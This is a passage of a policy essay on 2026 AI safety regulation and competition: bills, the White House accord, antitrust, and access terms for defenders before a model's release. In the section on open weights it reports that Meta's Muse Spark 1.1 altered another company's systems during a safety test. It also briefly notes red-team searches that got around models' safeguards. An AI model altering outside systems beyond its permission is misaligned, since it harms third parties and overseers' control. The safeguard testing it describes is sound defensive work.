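| Who tests models | Evaluators registered with the Commerce Department, whom developers may pay | Government agencies or organisations they license |
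| Who can block a model | A federal judge, if the Commerce Department asks | The government, after a defined process |
| Danger required | Imminent risk of more than 50 deaths or severe injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | "Unacceptable risk to the public" |
| State laws | Federal law overrides state rules on disclosure, audits and incident reports | States may set stricter rules |

Most critics thought the bill would protect Anthropic from the government rather than from smaller competitors. Mother Jones' *Anthropic’s AI safety bill has an alarming threshold for government action* (2026) objected that officials couldn't act against a model that seemed likely to kill only a few people. It also reported that Anthropic spent more on lobbying Congress in the first half of 2026 than in all of 2025.

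Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, collected other objections in *Leaked Anthropic Draft AI Regulatory Bill Is Unacceptable and Troubling*. Nathan Calvin, an advocate of stricter AI laws, thought the bill would leave people less protected than existing law does, because it would also take away state courts' power to stop a dangerous model. Alex Bores, a New York legislator, pointed out that Anthropic had opposed overriding state laws without a rigorous federal system in its own framework. Bores sponsored the RAISE Act, much of which the bill would have replaced.

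Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law and AI called the bill "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act, which members of both parties introduced in the House of Representatives in the summer. He thought the bill's main weaknesses were that it let officials write almost no rules of their own and gave them less power to shut down a model in an emergency. He also criticised the lack of licences for auditors, arguing that without them auditors would compete to offer developers the cheapest and least demanding audits. Licensing would make that harder, but it could also make audits expensive and scarce, which would hurt small developers unless the law exempted them.

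Anthropic's head of federal affairs, Anthony Cimino, answered the criticism in a statement reproduced in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He said the thresholds for deaths and damage came from California law, and that courts should guard against abuse of the power to halt a model. He promised to narrow the override of state laws and to look for ways to stop developers from shopping around for a lenient evaluator. Bullock had acknowledged that a weaker shutdown power made some sense for anyone who didn't trust the president to use it fairly.

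Stigler's theory allows for companies seeking weak rules as well as barriers to entry. A large company can benefit from a rule that costs it little and prevents stricter ones. Small developers would benefit from such a rule too, and the public would bear most of the risk. So evidence that a company helped write a regulation doesn't by itself show that the regulation keeps competitors out.

### An industry body modelled on FINRA

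Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, proposed that the industry regulate itself through an organisation like the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA). FINRA is a private body that writes and enforces rules for American securities brokers, and most brokers that deal with the public have to join. Ramzanali and Lenhart (2026) report in *Regulating AI Well Requires Paying Down Our Regulatory Debt* that Altman, Elon Musk and Microsoft's Satya Nadella praised the idea. All of them run companies that could expect a say in such a body's rules.

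FINRA works under the Securities and Exchange Commission, a government agency that approves its rules, and under securities laws that Congress passed. Ramzanali and Lenhart argue that an AI body without a government agency overseeing it would be weaker than FINRA, which some critics already consider too lenient with brokers.

The risk to competition is separate from the risk of leniency. If a developer had to join the body before it could sell a model, and its future competitors decided who could join, it would be in much the same position as the generic drug companies that had to ask their competitors for samples. Government approval of the body's rules would reduce this risk, as would a right to join for any developer that met published conditions.

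A large developer doesn't necessarily expect to gain from safety review. Meta is one of the richest companies in the world and could easily pay for a review, but its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, reportedly told President Trump in a private call that a national AI regulator was a flawed idea. Meta had also put $65 million into its AI campaign for the midterm elections before withdrawing $25 million. The company publishes some open-weight models, which would be harder to release if a regulator required developers to control every copy.

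### The White House accord

On 29 September, President Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which owns xAI. According to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), each company promised to monitor its models for dangerous behaviour, have an internal team check that monitoring, hire an outside auditor, and have an independent board committee oversee the work.

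The companies met officials on 3 December to set dates. Besides hiring their auditors, they agreed to announce by 31 December how they would stop models from unexpectedly getting into computer systems. They are to have minimum standards for internal controls in place by 31 January 2027 and, according to CNA (2026), will aim for their board committees to meet by then.

The accord is voluntary, so for now it doesn't keep anyone out of the market. But the six companies also promised to meet regularly to set standards, which could spread to other companies. Large customers might start to require the same kind of audit, or Congress might turn the standards into law, which the accord says could make sense "over time". A start-up with three board members would then need an independent board committee to meet a standard set by six of the largest companies in the world.

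Baker Botts' *Recent Developments In The Trump Administration's AI Strategy* (2026) notes that some commentators also doubted whether the controls were strict or clear enough. Lina Khan, who led the Federal Trade Commission under President Biden, told ABC News (2026) that self-regulation by large technology companies had been "a proven failure". The White House has said much more about when the auditors must start than about who may see their reports, and it hasn't published its separate framework for reviewing models.

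### Ferguson's warning about a moat

FTC chairman Andrew Ferguson has warned that companies could use safety concerns to obtain regulations that work as a "moat" against competitors. He was responding in September to Amodei's call for slower development and for a narrow antitrust exemption so that developers could discuss slowing down. The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions* quotes him on companies that wanted both new regulations and an exemption: "They're asking for barriers to entry that will insulate their incumbency from challenge."

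Ferguson has interests of his own. He belongs to an administration that opposes broad new AI laws, and his agency was investigating several of the companies. He also helps lead the president's Super Intelligence Force, which is looking at how to use existing laws against AI developers.

In August, he had described competition among model developers as "pretty ferocious" and said that the cost of building a competitive model seemed to be falling, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Federal Trade Commission Chairman Sees AI Antitrust Risks Upstream* (2026). This suggests that developers have no secure position to protect yet. But his warning will matter more if costs keep falling, because a fixed review cost will then be larger relative to the cost of training. The hypothetical $15 million review adds 11% to the cost of a $140 million training run, but 50% to the cost of a $30 million one.

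Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian developer Cohere, argued that the rules shouldn't come from "a small group of commercially aligned companies behind an antitrust waiver". Cohere competes with those companies and would be outside the group. OpenAI's chief lobbyist, Chris Lehane, saw no need for a waiver because his company had already been discussing safety with Anthropic and Google. Plaintiffs have since filed antitrust lawsuits over the alleged coordination.

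*How an 'AI freeze' could make big AI companies bigger* (Allyn, 2026) reports that other critics fear a slowdown would strengthen the largest companies just as others were trying to catch up. The effect depends on who has to slow down. If only the leading developers postpone their training runs, everyone else gets closer to them. Anthropic's six-week delay considerably helps competitors that are only a few months behind.

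The critics are right to worry about a limit on the capabilities of every developer's models. Smaller companies could reach the limit but not pass it, so they couldn't win customers by offering a more capable model. The leaders would keep their customers and data centres, and could spend less on competing with each other. An agreement among the leaders that also covered prices or customers would be worse, and safety wouldn't require it.

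### Which features keep competitors out

The reply that safety review leaves the market open is well supported for the state laws already enacted, which exempt small developers from their heaviest duties. Stricter proposals could keep the market open or favour large firms, depending on their details.

| Feature of a review | Effect on competitors |
|---|---|
| Publishing a safety policy and reporting incidents | Little, because the cost is low |
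| Testing that starts at a high level of capability | Little, because a developer at that level has already spent much more on training |
| The same audits and security measures for companies of every size | Excludes some small developers |
| No deadline, or too few qualified testers | Hurts developers with only one product the most |
| A licence for the company instead of a test of the model | Can exclude a newcomer before it has built anything |
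| Standards or membership decisions controlled by existing developers | Gives competitors a say, as in the steel programme |
| A duty to keep every model's parameters secret | Excludes open-weight developers of any size |
| Power to block a model that fails a published test | Stops that model, but the developer can fix it and try again |
| Power to block a model without criteria or reasons | Lets officials favour one developer over another |

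Cost is the easiest of these problems to solve, because lawmakers can exempt small companies or pay for their tests. Control over approval is a harder problem. A start-up can raise $15 million from investors, but the money won't help if a competitor sits on the committee that decides whether its model is safe, or if an official can reject the model without giving a reason.

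## Terms of access that would fit both review and wide use

Officials could keep a safety review, and even a short head start for defenders, without giving the firms they admit a lasting advantage. To do so, they would need rules on who may apply, when a restriction ends and who checks the decision. Each of the ten terms below addresses a failure from 2026 or from another industry, and most have a precedent.

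| Term | Failure it answers | Precedent |
|---|---|---|
| Published criteria, open to any applicant | Nobody could apply to join the GPT-5.6 preview | Registration of pathogen laboratories |
| A fixed review period, after which release follows unless a written finding blocks it | Executive Order 14409 sets no date for general release | The FDA's deadline before 1962, which was 60 days unless it postponed the date, to 180 days at most |
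| Limits on a dangerous function instead of the whole model | The suspension of Fable 5 stopped harmless work too | Safeguards on GPT-5.5 and Fable 5 |
| An end date for every list, renewable only on evidence | Hospital certificate laws outlived their original purpose | Pathogen registrations, which expire |
| Equal prices and terms for all who qualify | Drug makers refused to sell samples to competitors | The CREATES Act |
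| Places for small operators | Project Glasswing's criteria favoured large suppliers | Section 2(c)(iii) of Executive Order 14409 |
| Access for independent researchers | Researchers can't apply for OpenAI's Red level | Access for outside safety testers |
| Publication of who got in and who didn't | Outsiders can't check the lists for favouritism | Steel tariff exemptions |
| Appeal to someone other than the decider | The order gives refused firms no basis to sue | Court orders under the CREATES Act |
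| Rules on conflicts of interest | Officials didn't verify steel producers' claims against applicants | Research centres that developers don't fund |

### Who can get in

The executive order has no criteria for trusted partners. A memo in the Federation of American Scientists' *From 3,700 Applicants We Announce the 2026 AI Safety Fellows* (2026) proposes that NIST, the federal standards agency, publish criteria based on an organisation's function after taking public comment.

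The memo cites the Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative as a warning. CISA, the federal cybersecurity agency, set it up in 2021 without clear membership criteria, and CISA's advisory committee later told the agency to explain how organisations could join. Five of the nine early members that the memo names also became launch partners in Project Glasswing: Amazon Web Services, CrowdStrike, Google, Microsoft and Palo Alto Networks. Without criteria, outsiders can't tell whether these companies are the most important defenders or just the ones that everyone in the field already knows.

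On a useful form, applicants would state whether they maintain software that others use, how quickly they have repaired past flaws and how they would protect their login. Organisations could register before any particular model was ready. Companies would learn to write good answers, and Krueger's work suggests that they would spend money on whatever helped them qualify. That is a reason to reward completed repairs, because firms trying to qualify would then fix software.

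Equal prices and terms would stop a developer from admitting a rival and then overcharging it. OpenAI published prices for the GPT-5.6 preview, so this is practical. Charging the full value of early access would leave firms little reason to lobby for a place, but it would also exclude most small organisations. Open criteria are a better way to reduce lobbying, because a place is worth less when every competent competitor can have one. Developers could still offer discounts, for example to volunteers who maintain open-source software, if they published them.

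Small operators need more than access to a model. Section 2(c)(iii) of the order, in the Federal Register, tells officials to help them get access but reserves nothing for them. Many defenders of critical infrastructure lack the money, expertise or trust to use AI at all, according to the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy's *Advancing America's Cyber Strategy with Differential Access*. A hospital with two technicians would gain little from a login. Officials could instead reserve some computing capacity for shared services, run by states or industry associations, that scan small operators' systems and help install repairs. The shared service would hold the login, which also answers the worry that small organisations would let the model leak.

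RUSI distinguishes governments, outside evaluators and defenders, but independent researchers don't fit neatly into any of these groups. They may find flaws in software they don't maintain or in the model's own safeguards, but giving them access creates more chances for theft or misuse. RUSI's *Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (2026) matches types of access to their risks, and the same method would let a researcher with a good record work on a restricted model in a secure environment. *Position* (2025) proposes requiring frontier developers to release small "analog" models, which researchers could study more freely. However, a small model might lack the ability that made the large one dangerous.

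### When a restriction ends

A deadline protects developers from a reviewer who never decides. Under OpenAI's June plan for federal rules, CAISI, the government's testing centre, would have to evaluate each model before release. It couldn't block the model, and the developer could go ahead if CAISI missed the deadline. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) objects that such a review is limited by CAISI's capacity to keep up. An overworked reviewer could let a dangerous model through by missing the deadline.

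One remedy is to allow a single extension of perhaps 15 days if the reviewer names the unfinished test in writing. The other is more funding for CAISI. Sexton (2026) asks for at least $100 million a year in *Check Before Launch*, a memo for the think tank Third Way. He puts CAISI's current budget at $15 million, somewhat more than the Associated Press reported.

Blocking a release based on a finding would also require a new law, because the executive order gives nobody that power. Two bills in Congress, the FRONTIER Act and the draft Great American AI Act, only partly supply it. Sexton explains that under the FRONTIER Act, private evaluators would have 72 hours to report an imminent catastrophic risk to the Commerce Secretary, who could then suspend the model. Neither bill requires anyone to decide, before release, whether the public should get the model.

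Limiting one function avoids most of the harm of blocking the whole model. OpenAI checks individual answers and also reviews suspicious accounts across several conversations, which helps it distinguish a persistent attacker from a security worker who asks similar questions. It used more than 700,000 hours of computing on A100s, an older type of chip, to search for general ways around GPT-5.6's safeguards. At $2 an hour this would cost about $1.4 million, so a medium-sized developer could afford a similar search.

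Limits on a model's functions can't guarantee safety, and someone found a way around Fable 5's almost immediately. But when a limit fails, the developer can first tighten it or switch off the related functions, and withdraw the whole model only if that doesn't work.

End dates for lists are hard to design. Sexton wants release decisions to be time-bound and, where possible, reversible, with trusted defenders getting access first. An official could meet that standard while renewing a list every month because dangerous flaws remained, and some always will. Between May and November 2026, Anthropic reported roughly 650 new flaws a month to maintainers of open-source software, who repaired about 100 a month. The figures aren't perfectly comparable, but a list that lasted until the backlog was gone might never end.

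Anyone who wants to keep access limited to an approved list for longer should therefore have to show that exclusive access is speeding up repairs and that a few more weeks would make a substantial difference. If volunteers are short of time, the remedy is to pay for more repair work, since keeping other companies away from the model won't help them.

### Who checks the decision

Officials could publish the names of admitted organisations when the exclusive window closes, which would help thieves less than publishing them on the first day. Refused companies may not want publicity, so officials could publish only the number of refusals by industry and reason, and give the companies' names to congressional committees. Investigators would then have the records they need to look for favouritism, though with 20 places they might miss a small bias.

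An appeal needs a written rule and an identifiable decision-maker, and the White House framework seems to offer neither. Axios reported in September that even the companies involved in drafting it were essentially relying on memory. The framework's review will involve officials from across the administration instead of one office. The Next Web adds that companies can't publicly evaluate or challenge the classified thresholds.

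Ordinary courts would be too slow to review a restriction that lasts three weeks. A small panel of security-cleared people from outside the deciding agencies could handle most cases, with five working days to rule on each. Its members would know less about the technology than the officials whose decisions they reviewed, but they could still tell when an applicant met the published criteria or officials had given no reason for a refusal. Only the refused applicant should be able to appeal. If competitors could challenge an approval, they would gain the same power to delay newcomers that hospitals have.

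Conflicts of interest are the hardest problem here because everyone qualified to test a model depends on somebody. The Federation of American Scientists wants research centres that the Defense Department funds, such as MIT's Lincoln Laboratory, to test models against the classified threshold. They would cost roughly $30–75 million in the first year and $20–50 million a year after that, and no developer could influence the result by paying them. But these centres depend on a department that has been in a legal fight with Anthropic. Sexton considers private evaluators, which might be better protected from the White House but could approve models too easily because the developers they audit would pay them.

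Developers could pay into a common fund, which an independent office would use to hire evaluators and assign them to models. This would weaken both kinds of dependence, though it would still matter who ran the office. The White House accord leaves such questions open. It neither names the outside auditors nor sets technical standards for their work, according to National Law Review's *Trump's AI Accord*.

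Competitors need a separate rule because, as AI Central's *The “Safety” Cartel* argues, a company that helps set a safety threshold can influence when a rival's model passes it. A strict ban on advice from developers would deprive the government of expertise, since it has few experts of its own. In Hyperdimensional's *What Should Be Done*, the policy writer Dean Ball says he knows nobody in the administration with experience at a frontier developer. Developers' staff could still give written evidence, which those affected could answer, but they could not vote on a competitor's model or a customer's application.

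### Small and large circles of defenders

Most proposals for tiered access would give defenders dangerous abilities before the public gets them, but they differ on how many defenders to include. In May 2025, an essay in Lawfare proposed "small, trusted coalitions" of developers and organisations such as Apple, CrowdStrike and the Linux Foundation, all three of which later became Glasswing partners. A small group makes sense if a few repairs protect almost everyone.

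In April 2026, OpenAI argued for giving more users access to strong models. TechInformed's *OpenAI expands cyber AI access for vetted defenders* describes the company's plan to verify more users, including state and local governments and small infrastructure providers, instead of restricting these models to a few approved organisations. Two months later, OpenAI limited GPT-5.6 to about 20 organisations at the government's request.

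The R Street Institute's *AI Makes the Cybersecurity Game Faster, Not New* argues against restricting access, because restrictions leave unselected defenders without the best models while attackers find capable ones elsewhere. It cites the Japanese company Sakana AI's claim that its own Fugu system matches Fable and Mythos. British government tests found leading open-weight models four to seven months behind in hacking, so a short restriction probably did keep some hacking capability from attackers in 2026. But R Street's argument supports a good rule for when to end a list of approved users. If anyone can get a similar model without approval, defenders should be able to get the restricted one too.

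### An antitrust exemption in exchange for open models

Frontier developers want to cooperate against theft and distillation without risking antitrust lawsuits. Arpit Gupta, Brandon Fuller and Sean Speer proposed a safe harbour, or legal protection, for this cooperation in *An American Answer to China's Open AI Models*, published by the Manhattan Institute, a conservative think tank, in October 2026. In return, a developer that claimed the protection would have to publish capable open-weight models on a predictable schedule, after independent risk evaluations.

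The proposal is mainly about China. Chinese open-weight models accounted for 41% of downloads on Hugging Face in the year to February 2026, compared with 36.5% for American ones. American developers release open-weight models irregularly, so businesses can't plan around them. Regular releases would also help companies left off an access list, because they could download an American model that no official could take away, and competition among hosting companies would keep its price low.

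How much this would help depends on the schedule. Suppose a developer at the frontier publishes an open-weight model every $p$ months, and each one matches what the best closed model could do $q$ months earlier. The open-weight model is $q$ months behind on the day it appears and $q+p$ months behind just before its successor arrives, so the average lag is

$$q + \frac{p}{2}.$$

If open-weight models were released every six months and matched closed models that were six months old, they would be nine months behind on average, much further than the four months Epoch AI measured for the best open-weight models. Releasing models every four months that were just two months behind would only match that figure. Gupta and his colleagues acknowledge that only a narrow range of models would be strong enough to compete with Chinese ones, safe enough to publish and harmless to the developer's intellectual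 property. It may sometimes be impossible for a model with strong hacking abilities to meet all three conditions.

Developers might not want the trade either. Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust* reports that current and former antitrust officials doubt that companies need an exemption to work together on safety. Stanley Woodward, who heads the Justice Department's antitrust division, offered a meeting to any frontier developer with a concern. A 2014 government statement already treats properly designed sharing of technical information about cyber threats as unlikely to break antitrust law. According to Just Security, however, company lawyers find the law too unclear to let researchers contact their counterparts at competitors. Start-ups have even less money for legal advice.

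The legal uncertainty is greater for agreements about how fast to develop models. Holland & Knight's *AI Pacing Agreements* explains that courts could treat these as competitors agreeing to restrict output, and that existing safe harbours protect them only partly. Developers would therefore value an exemption most if it covered the pace of development, but cooperation on pace could also harm competition the most. An exemption for sharing reports of theft would be safer for the public, but it might have too little value to developers to persuade any of them to publish a valuable model.

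Congress should at least ensure that any antitrust safe harbour doesn't let competing developers agree on which companies may buy their models. AI Central notes that a ProMarket analysis in April suggested Project Glasswing itself might violate antitrust law, but this limit makes sense whether or not that is right.

### A 51-day release

In this invented example, a new model is unusually good at turning software flaws into working attacks. The government gets access first and trusted partners next, as in the executive order that Skadden's *New AI Executive Order Calls for Frontier Model Security* (2026) describes. The example adds a date for everyone else to get access, and it assumes that Congress has given the reviewer power to block a release.

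| Day | What happens |
|---|---|
| Before 0 | Defenders and researchers register under published criteria. |
| 0 | The developer submits the model to one named reviewer. |
| 1–12 | Testers switch off the safeguards. The model turns 15 of 40 browser flaws into working attacks. |
| 13–20 | Testers get past the safeguards on day 15. The developer repairs them, and the repair survives new tests. |
| 25 | The reviewer sends the developer a draft finding and allows three days for a reply. |
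| 30 | The reviewer orders a 21-day period for defenders, then general release without attack-writing. With no written finding, the model could have gone on sale to everyone the next day. |
| 31 | All registered defenders can buy access at the same price, but only to find and repair flaws. Shared services start scanning for small operators, and researchers test the safeguards. |
| 38–43 | A refused software company appeals. The panel admits it. |
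| 47 | The deadline passes for evidence that defenders need more time. Most urgent repairs are nearly ready, and nobody asks for an extension. |
| 52 | Anyone can use the model, but only verified users can have it write attacks. Officials publish the list of defenders. |
| 142 | The limit on attack-writing expires unless new evidence justifies it. |

The public waits 51 days, two days longer than a frontier model typically keeps its lead. This seriously harms the developer, whose model might no longer be the best when most customers can buy it. The developer could shorten the wait by submitting the model while still preparing the launch. The reviewer could also have ended the process on day 12 if it had found by then that the model was no better at hacking than models already on sale.

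Only the 21-day window for defenders gives some customers an advantage over others. In the earlier example with invented numbers, repeating a window of that length with every model would eventually give admitted firms a lead of about 2 percentage points of market share, compared with 8.8 for two-month windows. The lead should be smaller here because the firms are allowed to use the model only for repairs. Some will be tempted to use it for other work, so the developer would need to check its logs.

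### If no safeguard holds

Suppose instead that testers keep finding new ways past the safeguards, and the developer's fixes all fail. On day 30, the reviewer issues a written decision that blocks general release and explains which attacks succeeded. The developer can resubmit the model at any time, or sell a weaker version without the dangerous ability.

Nine of the ten terms still apply. The exception is the limit on a single function, because the developer has failed to build that limit.

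Defenders may still need the model, but each one given access now adds more risk. Suppose, for illustration, that each organisation had a 0.1% chance of letting the model fall into the wrong hands during the window. If leaks were independent, the chance of at least one would be about 2% with 20 organisations and 18% with 200. The criteria should therefore be stricter than before. They might limit access to organisations that repair very widely used software and can protect the model well, but any applicant that met them would still get in, at the same price as the others.

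Small operators would receive repairs from the shared services without using the model themselves. Researchers would work on computers that the developer or the government controlled. Officials might have to wait longer before publishing names. The list would lapse after 60 days unless a new test showed that the safeguards still failed.

Appeals and conflict rules would matter more in this case, because officials could keep renewing the list through several generations of models. Restricting members to repair work would also matter more, because a bank could otherwise use a legitimate security emergency to get months of exclusive help with its ordinary business.

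### Criteria that must stay partly secret

Officials have good reason to keep the test questions, and perhaps the exact threshold, secret, but they could still publish the abilities they test for and the consequences of each result. Before testing begins, they could give an inspector general a sealed copy of the threshold, so nobody could change it after learning whose model was close. The Federation of American Scientists suggests that assessors report, for each standard, that the model exceeds the threshold, that it doesn't, or that the evidence is inconclusive. A developer could see that result and appeal to people with the clearance to read the rest. The sealed copy would show whether the threshold had changed, but the developer would still have to trust that it was sensible.

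Applicants for access are a simpler case, because an attacker learns very little from a rule that admits companies with a good record of fixing browser bugs.

### Open weights that nobody can recall

The administration's framework excludes open models, according to Axios, and states that nothing in it should restrict them after release. Tech Policy Press' *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open-Weight Models* argues that this is illogical. Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 altered another company's systems during a safety test, and Meta disclosed the breach weeks after it had started selling access to the model. Meta then planned to publish the parameters of the next version. If a similar problem came to light after publication, Meta couldn't withdraw the copies.

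Nvidia's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* supports open models but concedes that modified versions are hard to trace or reverse. It argues that defenders need open models to keep up with attackers.

Releasing a model by default after 30 days is reasonable if the developer can still withdraw it, but risky otherwise. Requiring approval without a deadline would be just as bad, because a slow reviewer could keep open developers out of the market. Thinking Machines Lab, a start-up led by OpenAI's former technology chief Mira Murati, has proposed a compromise. As SmarterX describes it, users would first get the model through a service the developer monitors, and the developer would widen access as the evidence allowed, up to full publication.

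The path from review to open release could have deadlines. If the reviewer found no serious danger within 30 days, the developer could sell monitored access, and after another 60 days it could publish the parameters unless a written finding blocked it. Testers would have to study the model without its safeguards, since users can remove them once the parameters are public.

Models that are no more dangerous than open ones already available could skip the extra 60 days. AI Frontiers' *Precaution Shouldn't Keep Open-Source AI Behind the Frontier* observes that the risks of models behind the frontier are increasingly well understood, while a frontier model may bring unfamiliar ones. Most small developers of open models would probably qualify.

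### Too little computing capacity

A developer may be unable to serve everyone who qualifies, even when the model is safe. The simplest response is to give every qualified customer less. If 250 organisations each want eight units of capacity and the developer has 1,000, each could have four. A smaller share is wasteful when a task needs all eight units, but customers could take turns using the full amount.

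A higher price for everyone would also reduce demand and show who valued the model most. But a rural hospital would probably drop out before a bank did, so officials would need to reserve some capacity for small operators beforehand.

If the developer really can serve only a few customers, it could admit those that maintain the most widely used software and choose the rest by lottery from the organisations that had already met the criteria. Firms couldn't influence the draw by lobbying. Researchers could also gather the missing evidence on entrenchment by comparing winners with similar losers months after access opened to everyone.

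### A danger that doesn't fade

A head start for defenders makes sense when the threat is to software, because they can repair the software before the model's general release. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, a few weeks of exclusive access for hospitals or drug companies wouldn't make its general release much safer, because people can't update the human body the way they update software.

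A permanent restriction on that one function may then be right, as long as everyone can use the rest of the model. But the function may have legitimate uses. According to the Federation of American Scientists, Stanford researchers showed in 2026 that AI-assisted design could help engineer viruses that attack bacteria. Other laboratories will want to do similar work, and they should be able to register under conditions like those for pathogen laboratories, with no limit on how many can qualify.

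On its end date, the restriction would come up for a new decision instead of expiring. Each year, for example, the reviewer would test whether better safeguards, vaccines or screening of synthetic DNA orders had reduced the danger, and would publish the reasons for keeping the restriction. Vaccines and screening could take many years to improve enough. If an equally capable open-weight model appeared, that would be a weaker reason to lift this restriction than to lift one on hacking tools, because cybersecurity defenders need to match what attackers have, while most people have no use for instructions on making a pathogen.
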